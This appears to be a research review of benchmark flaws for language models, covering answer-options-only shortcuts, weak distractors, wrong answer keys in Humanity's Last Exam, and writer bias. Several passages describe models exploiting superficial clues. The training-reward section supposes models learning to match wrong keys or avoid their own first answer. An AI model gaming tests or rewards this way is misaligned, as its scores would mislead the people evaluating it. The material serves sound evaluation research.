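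Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that a model's success without seeing the question doesn't always reveal a flaw. They read 180 written reasoning chains from three models that had seen only the answer options for school science questions. Some models relied on superficial features, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

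One example asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. The edit removed the clue without changing the chemistry, but this is only one case. The method also assumes that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. That reasoning passed three standard checks, but such checks can't prove the assumption.

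BenchMarker builds this distinction into its count. It records a shortcut only if the models choose correctly without the stem and their guess at the question is wrong. Models answered 83% of TruthfulQA items correctly from the options alone, but only 6% of items still counted as shortcuts after this filter. (The 83% happens to equal Chandak and colleagues' result, which came from a specially trained model and a different version of the test.)

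The 6% probably underestimates how many items models can answer for the wrong reasons. Nearly half of TruthfulQA is online, and a model that remembers an item can reconstruct its question from the options. The filter would count that as legitimate inference. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger acknowledge that they can't rule out leakage in their own experiment, though none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

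The two groups are also testing different claims. Working out the question from the options is fairly good evidence that a model knows the subject. But if the score is meant to show that the model can answer without help, Chandak and colleagues' objection holds, because the options are help however cleverly the model uses them.

### Weak distractors as a training signal

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied what poor options do in reinforcement learning. They estimate the chance that a model chooses the right answer after faulty reasoning as

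P = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the share of blind guessing, and s is the chance that faulty reasoning still leads to the right option, which is high when the distractors are weak. Suppose λ is 0.5, s is 0.6 and there are four options. Then P is 0.3 + 0.125, or about 0.43. Adding six options without changing s reduces P to 0.35. Keeping four options but improving the distractors so that s falls to 0.2 reduces P to about 0.23.

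To test this, the researchers cut ten-option questions down to the correct answer and one distractor. They trained two small models on these and tested them on ten-option questions. The distractor was the one the model chose most often, the one it chose least often, or a random one.

| Distractor used in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Random | 46.7% | 52.4% |
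| Strongest | 47.0% | 53.2% |

The stems and correct answers were the same in all three conditions, so the differences come from the distractors. Models trained with the weakest distractors soon got many questions right on every attempt and wrote shorter reasoning. In a separate check of 200 responses to medical questions, better distractors reduced the share with a right answer but faulty reasoning from 26% to 11%.

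Guo and colleagues also found that models did best when the test questions had the same number of answer options as the training questions. They think the models had partly adapted to the format, which a developer who trained and tested with the same number of options would not notice. Both models in the main experiments are small and much less capable than current ones, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

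### Repairs that add flaws

Several teams have released corrected versions of popular benchmarks. MMLU-Redux corrects MMLU's errors, including wrong answer keys. MMLU-Pro makes MMLU harder, partly by using a language model to write more wrong options, which raises the number of options from four to ten. GoldenSwag filters HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Balepur and colleagues ran their toolkit on all of them.

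| Benchmark | Items found online | Items with shortcuts | Average share of the 19 rules broken | Models' average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Redux | 44% | 13% | 12% | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% | 84% |

MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, as its makers intended, but some of the difficulty comes from flawed questions. The toolkit flagged implausible distractors in 17% of its items, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, up from 10%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor. A model that does the physics correctly still has to guess which of the two is marked correct.

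The new distractors also seem easy to recognise. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions, slightly more than its 39% on MMLU, even though random guessing now gives only 10%.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) shows that adding answer options can lower a current model's accuracy. Each Turkish question kept its five original options and gained five from other questions in the same subject. On 981 questions that GPT-6 Astra answered in both forms, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. It answered 115 questions correctly only with five options, and on 102 of these it chose an added option when given ten. Accuracy fell by 24.4 percentage points on questions with negative stems and by 5.9 points on the others.

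Borrowed options cause the most problems for negative stems, because almost any such option can be a right answer. If an examiner adds "hair loss" to Downing's original question, the question has two right answers, since chlorpheniramine doesn't cause hair loss either. Bayram changed the order and labels of the options at the same time, so the fall isn't entirely due to the new options. The paper doesn't recommend using the ten-option scores to rank models.

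Human checking helps reduce flaws in test questions. For *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge, models drafted the wrong answer options and annotators checked each one. BenchMarker found fewer writing errors in it than in any other benchmark that didn't come from student examinations. Even so, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 34% when given only the answer options, compared with 10% for random guessing.

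Asking a model to repair the items is less successful. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA items with a list of the errors detected in each item. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had a new error. BenchMarker detected these errors, so some may be false alarms.

### Separating the flaw from the question

Most of the evidence that flaws change scores comes from comparing flawed items with different, sound items. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, object that the two groups may also differ in content and difficulty. Long legal scenarios, for instance, may contain more unnecessary information than short chemistry questions and be harder for unrelated reasons. BenchMarker's random subsets show that chance alone doesn't explain the change in ranking, but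 they can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the kind of question it tends to occur in. Some of its judges are also among the models being tested. They may label an item unclear because it is hard for them, which would lower accuracy on "flawed" items even if the wording did no harm.

A paired experiment would address the objection. An expert would repair each flawed item while keeping the same learning objective and, where possible, the same correct answer. Other experts, without knowing which version was which, would check that the repair had removed the flaw, had not introduced a new one and had not changed what the item tested. The last check matters because, in a pilot that Moore and Diana review, only 14 of 20 economics questions kept their intended content after a model revised them.

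Each student should see only one version of an item, and all students should answer some unchanged items so that the groups can be compared. A model can answer both versions in separate sessions, but rewording a familiar item may make it harder to recognise from training. Tests of models should therefore include a third version that changes the wording but keeps the flaw. If a model scores 70% on the originals, 68% on the reworded items and 58% on the repaired ones, the clue added about 10 points and familiar wording about 2.

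A lower score after a question is repaired can mean that the question has improved, so the researchers can't tell from the change in difficulty which version measures reasoning better. They would need separate evidence about the same knowledge, such as pharmacologists' grades of explanations the model writes without seeing any answer options.

Researchers could use the same pairs to test the effect on training. They would train one copy of a model on the flawed items and another on the repaired ones, then give both copies new items of each kind and some open questions. If the first copy did better only on flawed items, it would have learned to use the flaws.

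## What happens when only questions that models fail are kept

Data companies often use a difficulty filter, which keeps a question only if current models fail it. This can make flawed questions more common in the final set, even if the writers make no more mistakes than before. The filter removes easy questions, as intended, but it keeps nearly every question whose answer key is wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing.

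### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper describing the procedure, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed.

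A contributor entered a question, its answer and a written solution on a website, which first tested the question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

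Two rounds of human review followed. In the first, reviewers with graduate training rated the questions and suggested improvements, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In the second, the organisers and selected reviewers chose from the questions with good ratings. The version that Phan and colleagues released in January 2025 had 3,000 questions. The organisers then invited the public to report errors and removed some questions, and Scale AI replaced some of those from a backup pool. The final exam has 2,500 questions. About three-quarters ask for a short answer, and 41% are mathematics.

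When *Humanity's Last Exam* was released, even DeepSeek-R1, which had not been used to filter the questions, scored below 10%. Scores are now much higher. Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI products, lists Anthropic's own results for Claude Fable 5.1 as 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, and newer models probably do better. In an independent run published by Artificial Analysis, the slightly older Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5%, close to the 57.8% Anthropic reported.

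How good a score of 60.9% is depends on how many of the answer keys are correct. If 15% of the keys were wrong, a perfect model would score only 85%, and a model that scored 60.9% without matching any wrong keys would have correctly answered about 72% of the questions with correct keys.

### The arithmetic of the filter

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never give the answer in a wrong key. Keeping only the questions that models fail removes 760 sound questions and no faulty ones. That leaves 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so about 21% of the remaining keys are wrong. If models solve 95% of the sound questions, about 51% of the remaining keys are wrong.

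| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Wrong keys as a share of what is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no filter) | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

In general, let w be the share of submissions with a wrong key, p the chance that the models solve a sound question, and m the chance that they match a wrong key. Then

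share of wrong keys after the filter = w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

Better models have a higher p, so a filter that does little harm with weak models can do a lot of harm with strong ones, unless writers find harder questions that are also sound.

The numbers for Humanity's Last Exam are similar to those in the example. Contributors made 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 19% of them, which left 13,000 questions for reviewers. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong answer key and the models failed every one of those, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. If only 2% had a wrong key, the share would be 11%. These estimates are rough at best, because contributors could try several versions of one question and nobody knows how many attempts had wrong keys.

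Models sometimes match a wrong key, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the writer. If they match 20% of the wrong keys in the first example, the filter keeps 40 questions with wrong keys instead of 50, and their share of the kept questions falls from 21% to 17%. The share would be the same as before filtering only if models matched wrong keys as often as right ones.

The calculation works even if sound questions vary in difficulty, because p can be an average. But p depends on how many models the filter uses. If a question is kept only when every model fails it, p is the chance that at least one model solves a sound question. Six models that each solve 40% of the sound questions would together solve 95% if their successes were independent. In practice, models tend to solve the same questions, so the combined figure would be lower, but each added model still raises it.

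The assumed 5% may be too low for questions this hard, because the writers are working near the limits of their knowledge. Some contributors probably also reworded questions until the models failed. Rewording can improve a question, but it can also make it ambiguous or wrong, and the website would still accept it.

Reviewers can bring the share of wrong keys back to 5% without discarding sound questions, but only if the percentage of wrong keys they catch matches the percentage of sound questions that models solve. That is 80% in the first example and 95% in the second. Reviewers who may stop after five minutes are unlikely to catch that many on questions that every model failed.

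The filter makes wrong answer keys that were already in the question set easier to find. Reviewers have to search 240 questions for the 50 faulty ones instead of all 1,000. A developer who uses the time saved to have other experts solve each remaining question from scratch could end up with an exam that is both hard and accurate.

### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published a check of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The check combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse compared the answers and their reasoning with the scientific literature and found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. It blamed the incentive to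 write questions that models fail.

One of the disputed questions asks how long the contents of a single-dose drug ampoule stay usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring pharmacists to use ampoules immediately. FutureHouse also found a slide online that could mislead a reader into answering "one hour", and noted that AI research tools often make this mistake. The key therefore gives the mark to a model that trusts the slide over a more careful one.

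Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper with a new expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They put the rate for the whole exam at 15.4%. They consider this normal for tests at this level and point out that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. They also argue that most of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's comes from how disagreement is counted. Their 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

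The argument about counting is a good one. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions, independently, about 27% of sound questions will draw at least one objection, but only about 3% will draw two or more. The comparison with physicians is a weaker defence, because the exam's guidelines asked for questions with one objectively correct answer. If experts can't agree on an answer key, matching it is poor evidence that a model reasons well, whichever expert is right.

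The largest audit came in February 2026 from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then reviewed this evidence and approved 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and the internal experts chose or combined these proposals, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are undecided.

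| Audit | Questions covered | What the auditors counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Answers that published research directly contradicts | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Questions on which experts disagree with the key | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
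| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | Questions that passed without any change | 668 of 2,500 |

Only 27% of questions passed Alibaba's check unchanged, but not all of the other 73% have wrong answer keys. Many repairs affect only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, and others fix notation. The team also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what the answer is, and tended to leave doubtful questions from other fields undecided. The 689 undecided questions can therefore include a history question in which no one has found a mistake.

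The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many errors matter. Zhai and colleagues ran leading models on the text-only questions before and after repair. In the table, "repaired" means the team changed the question or the answer, not just the solution.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after repair | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
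| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall, and DeepSeek gained about 11. If only the repaired questions changed, dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on those questions gives their share of the exam. That share is 26% for five of the seven models with published results. So about a quarter of the text-only questions probably had a fault in the question or answer key serious enough for the team to change it.

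Once the faulty questions were repaired, every model scored higher on them than on the exam as a whole. Grok scored 43% on them and 29% overall. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the filter, since many of these questions would have entered the exam because they were faulty rather than hard. Recent models matched the original key on 8–20% of these questions, which gives a rough estimate of m, though some of those keys were right and only the wording was faulty.

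The repairs changed the gaps between the models' scores but not their ranking. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The original answer keys had also made the models look overconfident. Zhai and colleagues measured how far each model's stated confidence was from its accuracy, on a scale where 0 is perfect. GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions.

Some of these gains may come from the audit's method. Because the auditors used models' answers as evidence, they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models disagreed with it than when models made the same mistake. They may also have found it easier to certify a repair that matched the models' answers. Both effects would raise scores after repair, so the gain of 7 to 10 points is probably somewhat larger than the amount by which the errors had lowered the models' scores.

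### Obscure facts, traps and blind spots

Even if every answer key were right, the filter would change what the exam measures. A model can fail a question because it needs difficult reasoning, because almost nobody has written down the relevant fact, or because the wording is easy to misread. The filter keeps all three kinds of question, and many specialists find it easier to come up with an obscure fact than a new problem. The organisers' prizes for quality created an opposing incentive, but they covered only 550 questions.

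One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse called this trivia and also disputed the answer, because oganesson is probably a solid and geochemists don't count it as terrestrial matter. A model that knows the noble gases well would probably consider only the natural ones and answer radon. Such a question may often defeat models, but a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well it reasons about chemistry.

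Another question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The written solution rules out three of the listed foods because they come from New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly. This is somewhat clever, but it only eliminates options and gives no evidence of what snakeflies eat. FutureHouse couldn't find good evidence for nectar, the answer marked correct.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to the exam's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions. All 29 models got the same 85 questions wrong. If they had guessed blindly and independently among five options, all of them would have missed only about one question in 650. Some questions have up to 21 options, which makes it less surprising that every model missed them, but blind guessing still can't easily explain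 85 such questions. The models seem to be drawn to the same wrong options. They may share a gap in knowledge or fall into the same trap, or they may be right and the answer key wrong.

Questions that every model fails make an exam harder but don't help rank the models. Sharma and colleagues found that the multiple-choice part of the exam distinguishes best between models of moderate ability, and that its precision drops sharply for the strongest ones. The filter was meant to leave room to measure the strongest models, but in this part of the exam it has done so only to a limited extent.

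The filter also puts the models it uses at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large set of questions, and whether A solves a question has nothing to do with whether B does. If only the questions that A fails are kept, B still scores 50% on them, while A scores close to zero, getting a few right because its answers can vary between attempts. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that B reasons far better, although the models did equally well on the full set.

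Sharma and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's unusually low result in their analysis to an unstable estimate caused by low or inconsistent scores. GPT-4o's role as one of the filter models may also have contributed, and would affect its scores in every subject. Humanity's Last Exam used filter models from several companies, which at least spread this disadvantage among them. DeepSeek-R1's low score at release shows that the questions were also hard for a model outside the filter. The risk of selecting questions that exploit one model's particular weaknesses is greater when writers test them on only that model, as Toptal's engineers did with Claude Opus 5.

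### When filtered questions become rewards

Developers are not supposed to train on Humanity's Last Exam, but they do buy training items that are accepted only if a model fails them, and Mercor sells a training set named after the exam. The effect of a wrong answer key in such a set depends on whether the model ever matches it. If it never does, all its attempts earn 0, and the usual training methods have nothing to reinforce because no attempt scores above the average. This wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false.

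A model learns something false when it occasionally matches a wrong key. One question that Zhai and colleagues repaired is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the main model accepts or rejects piece by piece. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate if the two models are identical. In theory the answer is exactly 1. The original key's answer was less than 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps.

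Suppose a model attempts this question 16 times during training, answering exactly 1 in 12 attempts and less than 1, because of rounding, in the other four. The original key rewards only those four, so training makes the model more likely to bring hardware details into a question about theory. The repaired key would reward the other 12 instead, so training would make the model less likely to do this.

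Questions with wrong keys account for a smaller share of the rewards than of the question set. In the first example, the filter left 190 sound questions and 50 with wrong keys. If the model matches the key in 20% of attempts on the sound questions and 5% on the others, only about 6% of its rewards come from wrong keys, although 21% of the keys are wrong. But developers may filter more than once, dropping the questions that the model has learned to solve. If the model learns to solve half of the sound questions and the developer drops them, 95 sound questions remain alongside the same 50 with wrong keys, and the share of wrong keys rises from 21% to 34%. Another such round raises it to 51%.

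A filtered set could also teach a model to avoid its own first answer, even if every answer key is right. Suppose a set contains only four-option questions that the filter model gets wrong, and a developer uses it to train a model that starts with the same first answers. The new model is never rewarded for choosing its first answer. Picking at random among the other three options is rewarded a third of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing among all four. On ordinary questions, where the model's first answer is right 80% of the time, the same habit would reduce its accuracy to about 7%.

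This is an extreme case, since a model that can solve some of the questions gets more reward by solving them than by avoiding the option it would normally choose. Avoiding that option would help mainly on questions the model can't solve, and a difficulty filter selects for those. Developers can reduce the benefit by mixing in sound questions that models already answer correctly, so that the obvious answer is often right.

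A question that the model gets right once in eight attempts may be a hard question with a correct key or an easy one with a wrong key. The rewards look the same in both cases and can rise during training in either. To tell them apart, the developer can ask experts to solve the question without seeing the key, and read the attempts that earned a reward. HLE-Verified supplies both the original and the corrected keys, so researchers could also train one model on each set and compare them to measure how far bad habits learned from wrong keys spread to other questions.

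## How the habits of individual writers reach the model

People who write many items tend to reuse phrases, invent the same kinds of wrong answer and set the same traps. If the same people write a model's training and test items, the model can score higher by learning their habits. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and from models much weaker than today's.

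### Three tests for writer bias

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets that crowd workers wrote. For MNLI, a worker read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to identify which. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice science questions, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on each dataset.

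The first test labeled every item with a code identifying its writer. If one writer uses "always" mostly in wrong options and another mostly in right ones, a model given the code can use the word as a clue to the answer. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

In the second test, the model read an item and chose its writer from the five most productive writers and "other". The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when the model finds all of a writer's items and never credits that writer with anyone else's.

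The third test used items from writers the model had not seen in training. For each dataset, the researchers picked five groups of five less productive writers. For each group, they trained the model on everyone else's items and tested it on the group's. They compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on a random split of the same size, where the same person could have written both training and test items.

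| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's code | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's code | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| F1 for recognising productive writers | 0.8 for the top writer | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
| Change in accuracy on groups of unseen writers | −12 to −23 points | −10 to +7 points | −5 to +3 points |

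On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions and the results varied between runs, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

Some writers may simply write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held back all the items by one productive writer, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set and removed the same number of other items. If the writer's questions were only harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the top writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MNLI. The added items may also have taught the model about the writer's favourite subjects, so the gain may not come entirely from wording.

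MNLI has over 1,000 items per writer, far more than the other two datasets, so having many items per writer isn't enough to cause the problem. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even division of work made the model more robust.

### Writer-disjoint tests

Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training items and the test items. A test that follows this rule is called writer-disjoint. The usual random split typically puts each writer's items in both sets. If 100 people write 25 items each and the developer trains on a random 80%, the training set will contain, on average, about 19 items by the person who wrote a given test item.

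*Beyond Demographics* (2025) applied the same idea to labels. It tested whether models could predict how individual people judge a text. Nobody in the test set appeared in the training set, though the same texts could appear in both.

A writer-disjoint test removes the advantage of knowing a particular person's habits. It doesn't remove habits that all the writers share.

### Mental shortcuts and copied examples

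In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied why some writers' items are easier to exploit. They had 73 crowd workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded working times and keystrokes. They looked for signs of mental shortcuts, such as always typing the correct answer first, copying wording from the passage, or taking the answer from the passage's first or last sentence. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

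Models that weren't given the passage, or that relied on overlapping words, did better on questions from writers who tended to take shortcuts. Low time and effort predicted this less strongly than the other signs of shortcut-taking. This is somewhat reassuring given the time pressure on data workers, though the writers studied were not specialists.

The researchers also trained models on items from the third of writers most prone to shortcuts. Averaged over seven ways of measuring shortcut use, accuracy on the remaining writers' items was 85.1%, compared with 87.5% after training on as many items from randomly chosen writers. Part of the difference may come from the test, since the remaining items were probably harder. An ordinary random split also gave 87.5%, so testing on unseen writers made no difference by itself in these averages, although Malaviya and colleagues say they replicated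 Geva's result.

Writers also pick up habits from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets whose crowd workers had seen about eight example items on average. In a typical dataset, 73% of the examples followed one wording pattern, and so did about 60% of the items the workers then wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the examples asked for a name ("What is the full name of..."), but 57% of the training items and 60% of the test items did. For two datasets, the researchers also collected items from workers who had seen no examples, and the patterns were much rarer in those items.

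To measure the effect on models, the researchers trained two sizes of one model only on items that followed the pattern. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model scored 8.6 points lower on items without the pattern than on items with it, and the larger model scored 4.4 points lower. Training on all the items reduced the gaps to 5.2 and 1.5 points. Both models are far smaller than today's, which may therefore be less sensitive to such patterns. A writer-disjoint test wouldn't reveal these gaps, because all the writers had seen the same examples.

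### Specialists and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Geva and colleagues' three tests using items written by specialists and a leading current model. Two studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who had each labelled the same sentence pairs and explained every label. A simple classifier identified the writer of a single explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified the writer 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 explanations by one person. Averaging cancels out differences in subject matter and leaves the writer's recurring habits. For the same reason, training a model on many items by one person may make that person's habits easier to learn.

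Chen and colleagues then tried to make two newer but still small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, imitate each person. Showing a model 50 of the person's explanations, or a written profile of the person, gave unreliable results, but training it further on the explanations worked better. So a model can absorb habits in training that it fails to pick up from examples in a prompt.

The second study, *RubricRAG* (2026), trained models to write grading rubrics like those people wrote for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and for a set of research tasks. The models' rubrics were close to the human ones in wording but did less well when a language model judged whether the criteria meant the same thing. This is weak evidence that a model can learn how experts phrase their criteria better than it learns what they look for.

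### The effective number of items

Even if a model has never trained on a writer's items, items by the same person don't provide fully independent evidence about it. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between a model's scores on two items by the same writer. It is 0 if success on one item says nothing about success on the other, and 1 if the model always gets both right or both wrong. If each person writes m items and the score on a single item has variance σ², the variance of the average over n items is

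σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The 1 in the bracket stands for the item's own random error. The rest comes from the writer's other m − 1 items, whose errors partly repeat it instead of cancelling it. Dividing n by the bracket gives the number of independent items that would be equally precise:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 100 writers each produce 25 items, for a total of 2,500, and the correlation between a model's scores on items by the same writer (ρ) is 0.1. The effective number of items is 2,500/3.4, or about 735. For a model that scores 60%, the typical random error rises from about 1.0 percentage point to 1.8.

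| Writers | Items per writer | Effective items, ρ = 0.02 | Effective items, ρ = 0.1 | Effective items, ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 100 | 839 | 229 | 81 |
| 100 | 25 | 1,689 | 735 | 305 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,315 | 1,786 | 1,136 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With 100 writers and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number of items stays below 1,000 however many each person adds. An uneven division of work lowers it further. The top writer of OpenBookQA wrote 24% of its items. If one person wrote that share of the 2,500 items and the other 99 split the rest equally, the effective number would fall from 735 to about 150. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. If they had all contributed equally, it would have about 2,170 effective items at the same ρ.

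The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and no benchmark seems to have published an estimate for its own writers. But other kinds of grouping can have large effects. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage in DROP, a reading test, made the standard error (the typical random error of the average) 3.05 times as large. Its 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. For another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%.

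This correction is needed for claims about how a model would do on items by other writers, but not for claims about these 2,500 items alone.

### Comparing two models

When two models are compared, the correlation that matters is between their score differences on items by the same writer. If a writer's items are equally hard for both models, they lower both scores and leave the difference unchanged. If the items contain a clue that only one model uses, the difference shifts on all of them. The correlation can therefore be high for each model's scores but close to zero for the difference, or the other way round.

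*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the formula to differences between neighbouring models in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard, with the questions grouped into 14 subjects of about 859 each. The median correlation was only 0.001, but in groups this large even that nearly halves the effective number of questions. For the models in fourth and fifth place, the correlation was 0.036, which reduced the effective number of questions from 12,032 to about 380. Reliably detecting the 6.6-point gap between these two models would take 432 questions if the grouping were ignored, but more than the full 12,032 when it is taken into account. Accounting for the grouping also raised the number of neighbouring pairs that the benchmark couldn't reliably separate from four of nine to six.

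Kotawala grouped items by subject, so these aren't estimates of writer effects. If a benchmark recorded who wrote each item, researchers could run the same calculation by writer. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models directly from their score differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more models, and warns that a single pooled estimate can mislead when some groups are much more repetitive than others. Items grouped by writer would fit that description if a few of the writers were formulaic.

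### The writer as a source of variance

Generalizability theory, a later development of classical test theory, splits measurement error by its source. With the writer as one source, a model's score on an item becomes

score = overall average + model + writer + (model × writer) + remainder

The "writer" term measures how difficult a writer's items are overall, which affects all models alike. The "model × writer" interaction term measures how much a writer's items favour some models over others.

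| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First writer | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Second writer, harder for both models | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Third writer, with an interaction | 50% | 60% | −10 |

Replacing the first writer with the second lowers both scores by 20 points, but A stays 10 points ahead. Replacing the first with the third reverses the ranking.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) ran a similar test on benchmark questions rewritten in 1,200 styles. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the styles that lowered one model's score also tended to lower another's (correlation 0.84). On CosmosQA, a test of common sense, the correlation was close to zero (0.07). Some styles seem to have been harder for models in general on CoQA. On CosmosQA, different styles may have been harder for different models, or style may have made no difference and the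 scores varied by chance.

When comparing models, the error that remains after overall difficulty cancels is

interaction variance / number of writers + remaining variance / number of items

If ten writers each shift a model's score by about 5 points, up or down, its average score still typically shifts by about 1.6 points, however many items they write. If each writer's effect varies by model, the difference between two models' averages typically shifts by about 2.2 points.

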